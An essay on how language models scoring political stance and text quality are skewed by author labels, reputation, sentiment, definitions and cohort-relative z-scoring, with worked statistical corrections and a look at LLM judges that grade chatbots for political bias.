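Removing names before scoring takes little effort and is worth doing, though a writer's hashtags, slang and favourite subjects can still reveal their side. A prompt that shows the author's name and each post's vote count adds more such cues. Researchers can test whether the name affects a model's scores by changing the named source and keeping the text the same.

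### When a label is legitimate context

Using a label is sometimes reasonable. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." Most readers would want to know who said it before deciding what it meant.

Bayes' rule says how much the label should matter:

odds that the author favours immigration = odds given the label × (how likely a supporter is to write this / how likely an opponent is to write this)

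Suppose 90% of one party's politicians favour immigration and 10% of another's do. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to write a given sentence, only the party label affects the estimate, and the probability that the writer favours immigration is 0.9 for the first party and 0.1 for the second. If supporters are 20 times as likely as opponents to write it, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.69. A good reader relies less on the label as the text gets clearer.

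Context can improve accuracy. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) describes work by Sucu and colleagues in which adding information about users improved stance inference on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%.

This defence works only if the aim is to measure the author's stance, because a measure of the text's position should give identical sentences identical scores. The label also has to be true, and the associations the model has learned about people with that label have to be accurate. Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that researchers can't easily check those associations, because they can't inspect all of the model's training data.

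The models relied on labels more than people did, but the experiment doesn't show whether they relied on them too much, because people may rely on them too little. The labels were random, so they carried no information about who wrote the statement and couldn't make either group more accurate. Answering that question would require statements with their true labels and an independent measure of what each author thought.

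Even accurate expectations about a party's members can distort comparisons between parties. The model uses the party label to produce each score, so part of any difference between parties comes from the model's expectations rather than from the text. The label also pulls the scores of people who disagree with their party towards the party's view, and those people are often the most interesting to study.

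### Scores from a name alone

An extreme version of the experiment removes the text. In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. They repeated this for every pair of parties around each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, then converted the answers into scores with a Bradley–Terry model.

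Across all years, the scores correlated at 0.77 with expert surveys, 0.68 with voters' placements and 0.49 with scores based on manifestos. For 2009, the correlation with the expert surveys was 0.78 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.88 for the newer Llama 3.1 70B and 0.60 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is also newer.

So when a model reads a manifesto and its score correlates at 0.88 with expert opinion, that alone isn't evidence that the model used the manifesto. A researcher can test this by collecting name-only scores too. Suppose the text-based scores correlate at 0.90 with the experts, the name-only scores correlate at 0.88, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.85 with each other. The partial correlation between text-based scores and experts, holding the name-only scores fixed, is

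(0.90 − 0.88 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.61

In this example, the text adds a lot of information. If the partial correlation were close to zero, the researcher could have skipped processing the manifestos.

Name-only scores agree least with what the parties wrote. Di Leo and colleagues think these scores measure something closer to a party's reputation than its policies. Part of the mismatch between the scores and the manifestos comes from how researchers turn manifestos into numbers, since a different formula raised the 2009 correlation from 0.44 to 0.69.

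A reputation can also be out of date. In their *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo and colleagues found that changes in parties' name-only scores from one election to the next were mostly unrelated to changes in any of the benchmarks. This was a hard test, because the benchmarks mostly failed to track one another's changes too. But a model that relies on an author's reputation is likely to miss a change of mind, even when the text it is given announces the change.

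Di Leo and colleagues also checked whether the model had seen the benchmark scores during training and was repeating them (contamination). They searched 103 releases of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training, for data files from the benchmark projects. Most of the links led to error pages, redirects or documentation. The archive had successfully collected 51 files in one common data format from the expert survey, but these contained mainly descriptions of the data.

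This makes direct copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, and the search excluded ordinary web pages, where articles could have discussed the experts' placements.

Another check used elections held after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The model's scores still correlated with the manifesto scores from those elections at about 0.5, much the same as for earlier elections. Those manifesto scores weren't in the training data, so memorising them can't explain the correlation. But most of the parties already had reputations by 2021, so this doesn't show that the model could place an unfamiliar party.

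### The model's own leanings

A model may also misread text because of its own political leanings, even when it has no information about the author. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) tested seven models on three stance datasets with four kinds of prompt. Accuracy differed significantly between political tasks, but it varied mainly by dataset and was about the same across models and prompts. That could mean that the models share a bias or that some datasets are harder. Accuracy was lower when it was less clear what a statement was about.

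Asking a model about its politics is a poor way to predict its labelling errors. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models described themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual political propositions placed them on the libertarian left. Neither result shows how the models would label someone else's text.

Language models can err in opposite directions when labelling text. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small open-weight models on tweets. Zephyr labelled 73% of offensive tweets as harmless, while Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. On abortion, all three models gave too many neutral labels and underestimated the share of tweets opposing it by 24 to 40 percentage points. None of the four prompts fixed these problems for every model. Larger models should do better, but researchers can't assume that the remaining errors will cancel out.

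Tone is another source of error. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that emotional wording skewed models' stance labels. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined a similar effect in 9,830 news articles that experts had labelled as left, centre or right. The study estimated how much an article's sentiment towards a topic, such as Donald Trump, affected the label it got. With left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, going from fairly negative to fairly positive coverage of Trump had these effects:

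| Who labelled the article | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on expert labels | 0.16 |

Praise for Trump is a reasonable clue that an article leans right, but the models without fine-tuning gave it about twice as much weight as the experts did. A conservative critic of Trump would therefore tend to get a score that is too far left.

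This is weaker evidence than the party-label experiments, because nobody changed the articles' sentiment while keeping everything else the same. Llama also produced both the sentiment scores and the ideology labels, so the two may share errors. The finding about fine-tuning is fragile too. In an earlier analysis of 1,265 articles, Chatterjee concluded the opposite, that fine-tuning had taught the model to rely on sentiment in a way that experts didn't.

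### The model's own definitions

Researchers usually try to control what a model measures by defining it in the prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested how well this works using nine models and five datasets, where each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They had each model explain the concept in its own words and compared the explanation with the dataset's definition. Models labelled more accurately when their explanations were close to the definition. Signs that a model had memorised the texts didn't predict accuracy in the same way.

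Better instructions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and rarely the ones made with high confidence. Still, the models labelled fewer texts as toxic when Casanova and colleagues gave them a definition that was too narrow for the task, and more when it was too broad. A definition can therefore change the number of positive labels while leaving many individual mistakes uncorrected. The models were about as confident with the wrong definition as with the right one, so their confidence is a poor way to detect a wrong definition.

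Left-right scores show a similar pattern. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) reports that, for social policy sentences from British manifestos, adding detailed definitions to the prompt reduced the typical error from 0.99 to 0.88 on a five-point scale. The effect varied from sentence to sentence.

It would help to ask the model what "worried about AI" means before asking it to score the ten posts about AI. If it describes someone who wants more regulation, its scores may measure support for regulation instead of worry.

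### What systematic error does to later results

Researchers rarely stop at the labels. They go on to compare groups, and a small systematic error can produce a difference that isn't there.

Suppose that half the members of each of two groups oppose a policy. The model correctly identifies 90% of the opponents in both groups. It wrongly labels 10% of the supporters in group A as opponents, but 20% of those in group B, perhaps because it expects people like them to oppose the policy. The measured opposition is

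Group A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

Group B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

With 2,000 people in each group, a five-point gap is about three times its standard error, so most journals would accept it as statistically significant. Collecting more data would make the false result look more certain. There would have been no gap if the model had the same error rates in both groups, since equal error rates generally shrink real differences rather than create false ones.

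Something like this may have happened with comments on German political parties' TikTok videos. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four model setups all found a higher rate of anti-immigrant comments for the centre-right CDU/CSU (25–38%) than for the far-right AfD (22–30%). Crowd workers found roughly similar rates for all the parties and didn't put the CDU/CSU above the AfD. The false result would have been more convincing because all four setups agreed.

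In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to relabel texts for 37 tasks from published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

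| Source of labels | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. In the first column, random labels rarely produced false differences because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced false differences three times as often, which suggests that its errors were related to the groups.

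Some of these "false" differences may not be errors, though. A result with p = 0.06 from human labels and p = 0.04 from model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two analyses barely differ. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion was highest near p = 0.05 but stayed substantial far from it. GPT-4o is old now, so current models may do better.

Even highly accurate labels carried some risk, which was 16% on one task where the labels had an F1 score of 0.96. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

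A dishonest researcher could produce false results much more often by choosing the model and prompt deliberately. Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference by choosing among the 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task. When they used only the seven best models, they could still do so for 70%. They recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt before seeing the results, and report every combination they try.

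### Correcting estimates with a random sample

Statisticians have a way to remove systematic error from group estimates. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate how far off the model is:

corrected estimate = model's average on all texts + average of (human label − model's label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels 60% of 10,000 posts as opposing a policy. People then label a random 500 of those posts. In this sample, the model labeled 305 posts (61%) as opposed, while people labeled 265 (53%) as opposed. The model overstates opposition by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8, or 52%.

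The researcher could have reported 53% from the human labels alone, but the model's labels improve the estimate. They show that the sample happened to contain slightly more opposition than the full set (61% compared with 60%), and they reduce the margin of error. If the model wrongly labelled 60 of the 500 posts as opposed and 20 as not opposed, the margin for the corrected estimate is about ±3.6 points, compared with ±4.4 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the model would take about 750 human labels. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only ±1 point, but it is 8 points too high.

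Naoki Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning and Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues' prediction-powered inference both develop this idea, and both extend it to regressions. In the simplest form, each post gets the value

ỹ = f + (R / π) × (y − f)

where f is the model's label, y is the human label, π is the probability that the post was in the human-labelled sample, and R is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The average of these values is the corrected estimate. The researcher has to know π, and it can't be zero for any post. Labelling only the posts that the model finds difficult would break this rule.

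Comparing groups requires human labels from each one. In the earlier example, the model was accurate on average for group A and 5 points too high for group B, so subtracting 2.5 points from both would leave the false 5-point gap unchanged.

Baumann and colleagues found that these correction methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but could raise the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives than combining a large set of model labels with human ones without correction. If the main danger is reporting an effect that doesn't exist, a small hand-labelled study may be the better choice.

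The corrected figure is also only as accurate as the human labels. If readers mistake sarcasm for sincere opposition, the correction moves the estimate towards their mistake. Joseph and colleagues found that people who read tweets often misjudged what the tweets' writers had said in a survey. A researcher who wants to estimate beliefs could survey a random sample of the writers and use their answers in place of the readers' labels. This would correct the estimate towards self-reports, provided those who reply resemble those who don't.

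None of this improves any one person's score. With 500 of 10,000 posts in the sample, π is 0.05. A post that the model labels as opposed and a person labels as not opposed gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19, which is meaningful only as part of an average. The other 9,500 posts keep the model's labels, and the correction doesn't show which of them are wrong.

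## Scores relative to a cohort

If a model scores everyone a point too high, it still puts people in the right order. So one response to a model's errors is to report how each author compares with a group, using the cohort-relative z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the author's score, m is the mean score in the chosen group (the cohort), and s is the cohort's standard deviation. If a cohort has a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an author who scores 7.0 has a z-score of +2.

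### What z-scoring removes

Suppose an author's posts really express a level of worry t, but the model reports a + bt. The constant a shifts every score up or down, and b (a positive number) stretches or squeezes the scale. If the cohort's real levels have mean t̄ and standard deviation s_t, the reported scores have mean a + bt̄ and standard deviation bs_t, so

z = (a + bt − a − bt̄) / (bs_t) = (t − t̄) / s_t

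Both a and b cancel out. For example, if three authors' real levels are 2, 4 and 6 and the model's estimates are 4, 5 and 6, both sets give z-scores of −1.2, 0 and +1.2.

Educational researchers call a consistent shift like this "severity". *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark student essays, points out that two human raters can agree equally well with a benchmark while one consistently marks more harshly. Z-scoring removes a model's severity, as long as the same model scores everyone.

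If different models score different authors, z-scoring the combined results does not remove differences in the models' severity. Z-scoring each model's results separately removes these differences only if the groups of authors are similar on average. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a better tool, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and the texts' positions together. This usually requires raters to score some of the same texts.

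Z-scores also make different dimensions easier to compare. Suppose a cohort averages 7.5 for clarity with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 3.0 for combativeness with a standard deviation of 1.2. An author who scores 8.0 for clarity and 4.2 for combativeness has z-scores of +1.25 and +1.0, so they are about equally unusual in both respects, even though their raw scores are far apart.

### What z-scoring leaves in

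The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every author. Suppose instead that the model scores half the cohort correctly and everyone else one point too high, perhaps because it associates their names with alarm about AI. The cohort mean rises by half a point. Relative to that mean, the second group is half a point too high and the first group is half a point too low, so z-scoring introduces error into scores that were originally correct.

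Nor does z-scoring undo bunching. If a model gives 8 to both moderately and extremely worried authors, they will still be tied afterwards.

The average z-score in a cohort is always 0, so z-scores can't show whether a group is worried. If every author became two points more worried over a year, nobody's z-score would change.

Researchers who study the US Congress have faced a similar problem. Interest groups such as Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal organisation, rate members of Congress on a selection of votes that changes every year, so a 60 in one year may not mean the same as a 60 in another. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, corrected for this with an index much like those economists use for inflation. The corrected ADA ratings showed a strong liberal trend in the average member. If they had z-scored each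 year separately, the average would have been 0 every year, so the trend would have vanished.

### Thirty forum profiles

Charlie Guthmann's *Automated Forum Profiles (beta)*, from May 2026, presents a prototype that profiles users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It covers the 30 users with the most karma, a total based on votes from other users. Guthmann made the profiles without asking them. For each user, a program randomly selected up to 10 posts and sent GPT-5.5 up to 6,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words) of each. The model scored every post on 41 dimensions covering causes, style, tone, stance and quality. Each profile shows the author's average scores, which readers can convert into z-scores relative to the 30 authors.

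The project cost about $20. Some 60% of that went on revising the rubric, which leaves about three cents per post for the rest.

Claude wrote the rubric and did the analysis. Guthmann explicitly didn't endorse either, beyond glancing at the results and finding them "vaguely in the right direction" for the people concerned. This is a quick prototype, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished research instrument. The full prompt is public, so readers can see exactly what went into the scores, which is rarely true of commercial profiling tools.

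One dimension measures an author's attitude to AI risk. A 1 means dismissing the idea that AI threatens human survival, and a 10 means thinking catastrophe is likely and AI is the priority. The prompt also lists treating short timelines as fact and saying AI must be stopped as reasons to give 8 to 10. These are four different views, so it isn't clear how the model should score someone who expects superhuman AI by 2028 and thinks it will go well.

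Another dimension measures how much a post resembles writing from the rationalist community, which is centred on the website LessWrong. Talk of "AI doom" counts towards this dimension too. The two dimensions will therefore correlate partly because of how the rubric defines them, and an author who writes about AI doom will look unusual on both.

The prompt includes the author's name and instructs the model not to let it affect the scores. A similar instruction failed to remove the effect of party labels in Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment. GPT-5.5's training data may well include information about these authors, since they are among the forum's most prominent users. The prompt also gives each post's upvotes minus its downvotes, which could affect the scores for quality. Any effect of reputation or popularity would vary between authors, so z-scoring won't remove it.

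The example prompt on the site shows that a score can also be based on someone else's writing. The post is a crosspost, an essay that the user shared but didn't write. Even if GPT-5.5 interpreted it perfectly, the score would go into the wrong person's profile. The essay also opens by quoting a critic whom it goes on to attack. When a long post begins with an opposing view, the 6,000-character limit may cut off the text before the author reaches their own.

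### Counting silence as a 5

On the stance dimensions, the model gives a 5 to any post with no evidence of the author's stance, and the program includes these 5s in the average. An invented example shows how this affects the AI risk score. Author A wrote two alarmed posts about AI and eight about other subjects. Author B wrote ten moderately worried posts about AI. The mean score is 5.6 in the general cohort and 7.4 in the specialist cohort, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5.

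| | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 9 twice, 5 eight times | 7 ten times |
| Average | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Z-score, general cohort | +0.4 | +2.8 |
| Z-score, specialist cohort | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Average without silent posts | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Author A sounds more worried than Author B whenever they write about AI, but looks close to average in the general cohort. Most of the gap between the two authors reflects how often each writes about AI. Author B goes from exceptionally worried to less worried than average when the cohort changes, although B's posts and their scores stay the same.

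In this rubric, a 5 can mean that the post is about an unrelated subject such as malaria, that it discusses AI without taking a position on the risk, or that it takes a position close to the middle. The midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, so a 5 is half a point below it, which is one standard deviation here.

The prompt includes a warning that a stance dimension averaging 5.5 across hundreds of texts is useless, and an instruction to prefer extreme scores when the evidence is clear. That doesn't solve the problem, because if 80% of posts don't address the topic and score 5, the average will be only 5.8 even if all the rest score 9.

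Z-scoring gives every dimension the same spread, even those on which the authors barely differ, so dimensions that few posts address can produce absurd z-scores. One of the 41 dimensions is whether an author approaches animal ethics in terms of rights or of reducing suffering. Suppose 29 authors never mention this and average exactly 5.0, while the thirtieth has one post that scores 8 and so averages 5.3. That author's z-score is +5.4, which would normally mean the author is very unusual. If the post had scored 6, the z-score would still be +5.4, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference.

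### Noise in ten posts

Ten posts are a small sample, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the sampling error large in z-units. Suppose a typical author's posts vary with a standard deviation of 1.3, another invented number. The average of ten independent posts then has a standard error of 1.3 / √10, or 0.41 points. The cohort's standard deviation is only 0.5, so this error is about 0.8 z-units, even though it is modest on a 10-point scale. The 95% margin is ±1.6, so author A's +0.4 could plausibly be anything from −1.2 to +2.0.

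Sampling error accounts for 0.41², or about 0.17, of the 0.25 variance in the authors' averages, so the reliability is only about 0.32. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take over 80 posts from each author.

This matters more when a profile has many dimensions, because readers look for whatever makes the person distinctive. If an author is truly average on all 41 dimensions, each dimension has this much noise, and the errors are normally distributed, about three of the author's z-scores will be above +1.5 or below −1.5 by chance. A description based on those three scores could sound specific but be entirely wrong.

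### Ideal points have no natural zero

Political scientists who estimate ideal points from votes use the same formula for a different reason. Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, explain that only the distances between legislators and bills affect the predicted votes. A scale from −104 to −96 predicts the same votes as one from −4 to 4. They therefore subtract the legislators' mean from each ideal point and divide by the legislators' standard deviation.

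Z-scoring loses nothing when the raw scores have no meaning of their own. But when a prompt's rubric defines 1 as dismissing AI risk and 10 as expecting catastrophe, the scores have at least a rough meaning, which z-scoring discards.

Researchers can instead fix the scale with "anchor" legislators, such as Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) points out that the anchors have to be clearly different from each other. Bafumi and colleagues warn against using a centrist, such as the Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, to decide which end of the scale is conservative, because a centrist could fall on either side of zero.

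### Bridging between legislatures

Scores standardized separately within each legislature aren't comparable across legislatures. A Republican with a z-score of 0 in a very conservative state legislature may be well to the right of one with a z-score of +1 in a liberal state. Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007) solved this in *A Bridge to Somewhere* by using "bridge actors", people who voted in a state legislature and later in Congress.

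They estimated one set of scores from state votes and another from votes in the US House of Representatives. They then used the bridge actors, who have both, to fit a line:

House score = a + b × state score

The shift and stretch are the same as before, but now there are data to estimate them. Suppose two bridge actors scored 0.5 and 1.0 in their state and 0.1 and 0.4 in the House. The line through them has slope b = 0.6 and intercept a = −0.2, so a colleague who scored 0 and never left the state legislature gets −0.2 on the House scale. Once every state is on the House scale, the states can be compared, even though nobody in the study had served in two state legislatures.

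The line depends on very few people. California had 14 bridge actors, Florida had 9, and Michigan and Pennsylvania had 8 each, so one unusual career could tilt it noticeably. The method also assumes that people vote the same way after changing jobs. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023) calls such assumptions "very strong" and notes that natural bridges, such as party leaders, may be the very people whose behaviour changes. Its model estimates, rather than assumes, which legislators keep the same position on procedural and final votes.

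*The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures* (Shor and McCarty, 2010) later avoided relying on careers by linking the states through a survey that had repeatedly questioned candidates for state legislatures.

The issue also affects comparisons of parties across countries. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) found that leaving out bias terms for country and time risked serious, systematic bias in about two thirds of their data.

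Bridging should be much easier with language models. A researcher who wants to compare two forums can have the model score the same set of texts alongside each forum's posts. Unlike a legislator, who might change between jobs, a text stays the same, so any difference between its two scores comes from the model or the prompt.

### The dispute over rescaled Wordscores

Wordscores had its own version of the cohort problem. To spread out the bunched raw scores of new texts, Laver and colleagues originally used this formula:

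rescaled score = m + (x − m) × (s_ref / s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the new texts' raw scores, and s_ref is the standard deviation of the positions assigned to the reference texts. The formula multiplies the z-score, (x − m) / s, by s_ref and adds the mean back.

Martin and Vanberg (2008), in *A Robust Transformation Procedure for Interpreting Political Text*, objected that the results depend on which texts a researcher scores together. For example, the raw scores for the 1997 British manifestos were 10.22 for the Liberal Democrats, 10.40 for Labour and 10.74 for the Conservatives, which the formula turned into the 5.0, 9.2 and 17.2 that matched the experts fairly well. If we leave out the Conservative manifesto and apply the formula to the other two, Labour's unchanged manifesto moves from 9.2 to about 14.7, which is close to where the experts put the Conservatives.

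In *Validating Wordscores*, Bruinsma and Gemenis (2019) re-ran the original test and concluded that researchers could manipulate Wordscores' agreement with experts by adding or removing manifestos. They also scored 117 parties in 23 countries and found that the results correlated poorly with experts' judgements, so rescaling wasn't the method's only weakness.

Martin and Vanberg's alternative also gives raw scores to the reference texts, then rescales all the scores so that the reference texts get their assigned positions. Adding or removing other texts therefore doesn't change a text's score.

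In their reply, *Compared to What?*, Benoit and Laver (2007) welcomed the new method and agreed that it avoided this problem. But they insisted that rescaling is a research design choice and doesn't affect whether the raw scores are valid. They also noted that the new method depends on the reference texts instead. In an artificial example, adding more of a shared, supposedly uninformative word to the reference texts moved one new text's score from −1.375 to −3.25 under the new method, while its score under the original formula stayed at about −0.62.

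Martin and Vanberg, in *Reply to Benoit and Laver*, answered that the raw scores had changed in the same way, so their method reflected them accurately. Wordscores treats a word that all the reference texts share as moderate, so a text that lacks it looks more extreme. Researchers who don't want this effect can remove such words before scoring. Martin and Vanberg also criticised the original formula for assuming that new texts are as spread out as the reference texts. Parties sometimes converge or polarise between elections, and the formula hides this.

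The two methods give opposite results for the Liberal Democrats. Their raw score rose from 9.98 in 1992 to 10.22 in 1997, which suggests a move to the right, towards the centre. Their 1997 score from the original formula, compared with their assigned position in 1992, suggests a move to the left, which is also what experts thought had happened. Martin and Vanberg acknowledge this but reply that the raw scores still suggest the opposite.

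I think both sides are right about different things.

Martin and Vanberg's method is the better way to report the raw scores, because its results don't depend on which other texts are in the batch. But if the experts were right about the Liberal Democrats, the raw scores were wrong, and no rescaling method can reliably correct them.

### Better ways to report the scores

Anchors are usually a better basis for comparison than a cohort. A researcher could choose one text that dismisses AI risk and one that is extremely alarmed, and have the model score both in every run. If they get scores of L and H, an author's position is

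(x − L) / (H − L)

Suppose the anchors score 2 and 9 and an author scores 7. The author's position between them is 5/7, or 0.71. If an updated model gives the anchors 2.0 and 6.9 and the author 5.5, the position is still 0.71. Like a z-score, this position stays the same when a model shifts or stretches all the scores, but unlike a z-score, it also stays the same when another author is added to the study. Using several anchors along the scale would also reveal where scores bunch together, and publishing the anchors would let readers judge what the numbers mean.

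Survey researchers have used this idea for decades. People interpret a left-right scale differently. To correct for this, John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey in 1977 used respondents' placements of the same politicians to estimate how each respondent shifted and stretched the scale, then adjusted where the respondents had placed themselves.

Anchor texts show where an author's writing falls between two other pieces of writing. Measuring beliefs would require people as anchors. For example, a researcher could survey some of the authors and use their answers to convert scores into expected survey answers, much as Shor and McCarty used a survey to put legislators from different states on a common scale. Neither kind of anchor removes errors specific to one author.

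Posts that don't address the topic should be treated as missing data, which gives the averages in the last row of the invented example. An author with no relevant posts should get no score. A profile should show the number of relevant posts beside each score, and it can separately report how often the author writes about AI, as Corti and Siraj did with salience.

Every score also needs a confidence interval. If the scores of relevant posts by the same author have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin is about ±1.4 for A and ±0.6 for B. The margin for the difference between them is about ±1.5, so A and B probably do differ, but the true gap could easily be much smaller than the two points observed.

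Shrinkage deals with the tendency of noisy scores to look extreme. It moves each score towards the cohort mean according to the reliability r:

shrunken score = m + r × (x − m)

A reliability of 0.32 reduces B's z-score in the general cohort from +2.8 to +0.9. That reduction may be too large for B, whose ten posts all scored 7, but ten posts aren't enough to establish that B is so consistent. Scores for authors with fewer posts are less reliable, so they should move further towards the mean.

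Shrunken scores are more accurate on average, but they make unusual people look more ordinary. The choice of group matters too. Bafumi and colleagues include the appointing president's party in their model of Supreme Court justices, mainly to fix which end of the scale is conservative. This also pulls each justice's estimate towards those of justices appointed by presidents of the same party. The pull is weak for a justice who has cast hundreds of votes, but for someone with only ten posts, it could be strong enough to hide their disagreement with their group.

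If a z-score is still useful, the sentence that reports it should name the group. Readers may take "2.8 standard deviations more worried than average" as a comparison with the general public. The prototype's cohort is the 30 highest-karma users of one forum, many of whom may write about AI risk far more than most people. A more accurate description would be "2.8 standard deviations above the average of these 30 authors, based on ten posts, with a margin of ±1.6".

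## What this means for language models used as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or ranks text, often text that another model wrote. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, label data and produce the scores that guide training. Like a stance scorer, a judge reads a text and returns a number for something nobody can observe directly, such as quality, honesty or political slant. It can therefore make the same mistakes, and assumptions about the author's beliefs can affect a grade that is meant to measure something else.

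### Grades that depend on the author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to an unspecified person, a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name.

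When the statements were given no source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models, with the largest overall drop for DeepSeek (6.2 percentage points). On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA". In both cases, the model seems to have rated how well the statement matched the views expected of its author. This is also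 a poor way to infer beliefs, because someone in China who argues for Taiwan's independence has given good evidence that they disagree with their government.

Germani and Spitale think this is a shortcut the models learned, not hostility to Chinese people. The pattern across topics fits that explanation. The effect did not appear on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

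These models are old, and the most dramatic examples are individual cases. The models also rated agreement, which isn't the same as quality. A judge that grades only an argument's logic might be less influenced by who wrote it.

Academic reviewing is closer to ordinary grading. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues had four models rate 330 papers with the authors' names removed or replaced. The models favoured elite institutions, and prominent male economists over prominent female ones. Reinstein and colleagues say they still need to double-check these details.

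An author's reputation may help predict whether a paper is good, just as a party label can help identify a politician's stance. But a journal that uses the judge to find good papers by unknown authors needs grades that don't depend on reputation.

### Grading chatbots for political bias

Sometimes the judge's task is to measure stance. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations in which a language model grades chatbots' answers for political bias. In one important way, this is easier than measuring a person's beliefs. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot believes its answers, because the answers are all that users see.

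OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five things: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

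OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written to illustrate OpenAI's own standard of objectivity. This check can show whether the grader applies that standard, but not whether people with different politics would consider it fair. OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agreed with human raters or with another company's model. The grader was also one of the models being evaluated.

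One finding was that strongly liberal prompts pulled the chatbots' answers further from objectivity than strongly conservative ones did. The chatbots may really be more susceptible to liberal prompts, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative, or the grader may have detected liberal bias more readily. Liberal and conservative human raters could help separate these explanations.

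Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposing requests on the same topic, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and judges whether they are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Two competitors scored slightly higher than both Claude models, so the grader wasn't simply favouring Claude.

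Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5, used as a grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. These figures measure consistency among models or among people, not how often the model agreed with people.

Chance could also explain much of the 92% agreement, because most pairs get the same verdict. If two graders labeled pairs at random, each calling 90% of them even-handed, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With that much chance agreement, 92% agreement would give a Krippendorff's alpha of 1 − 0.08/0.18, or about 0.56, well below the usual standard of 0.8.

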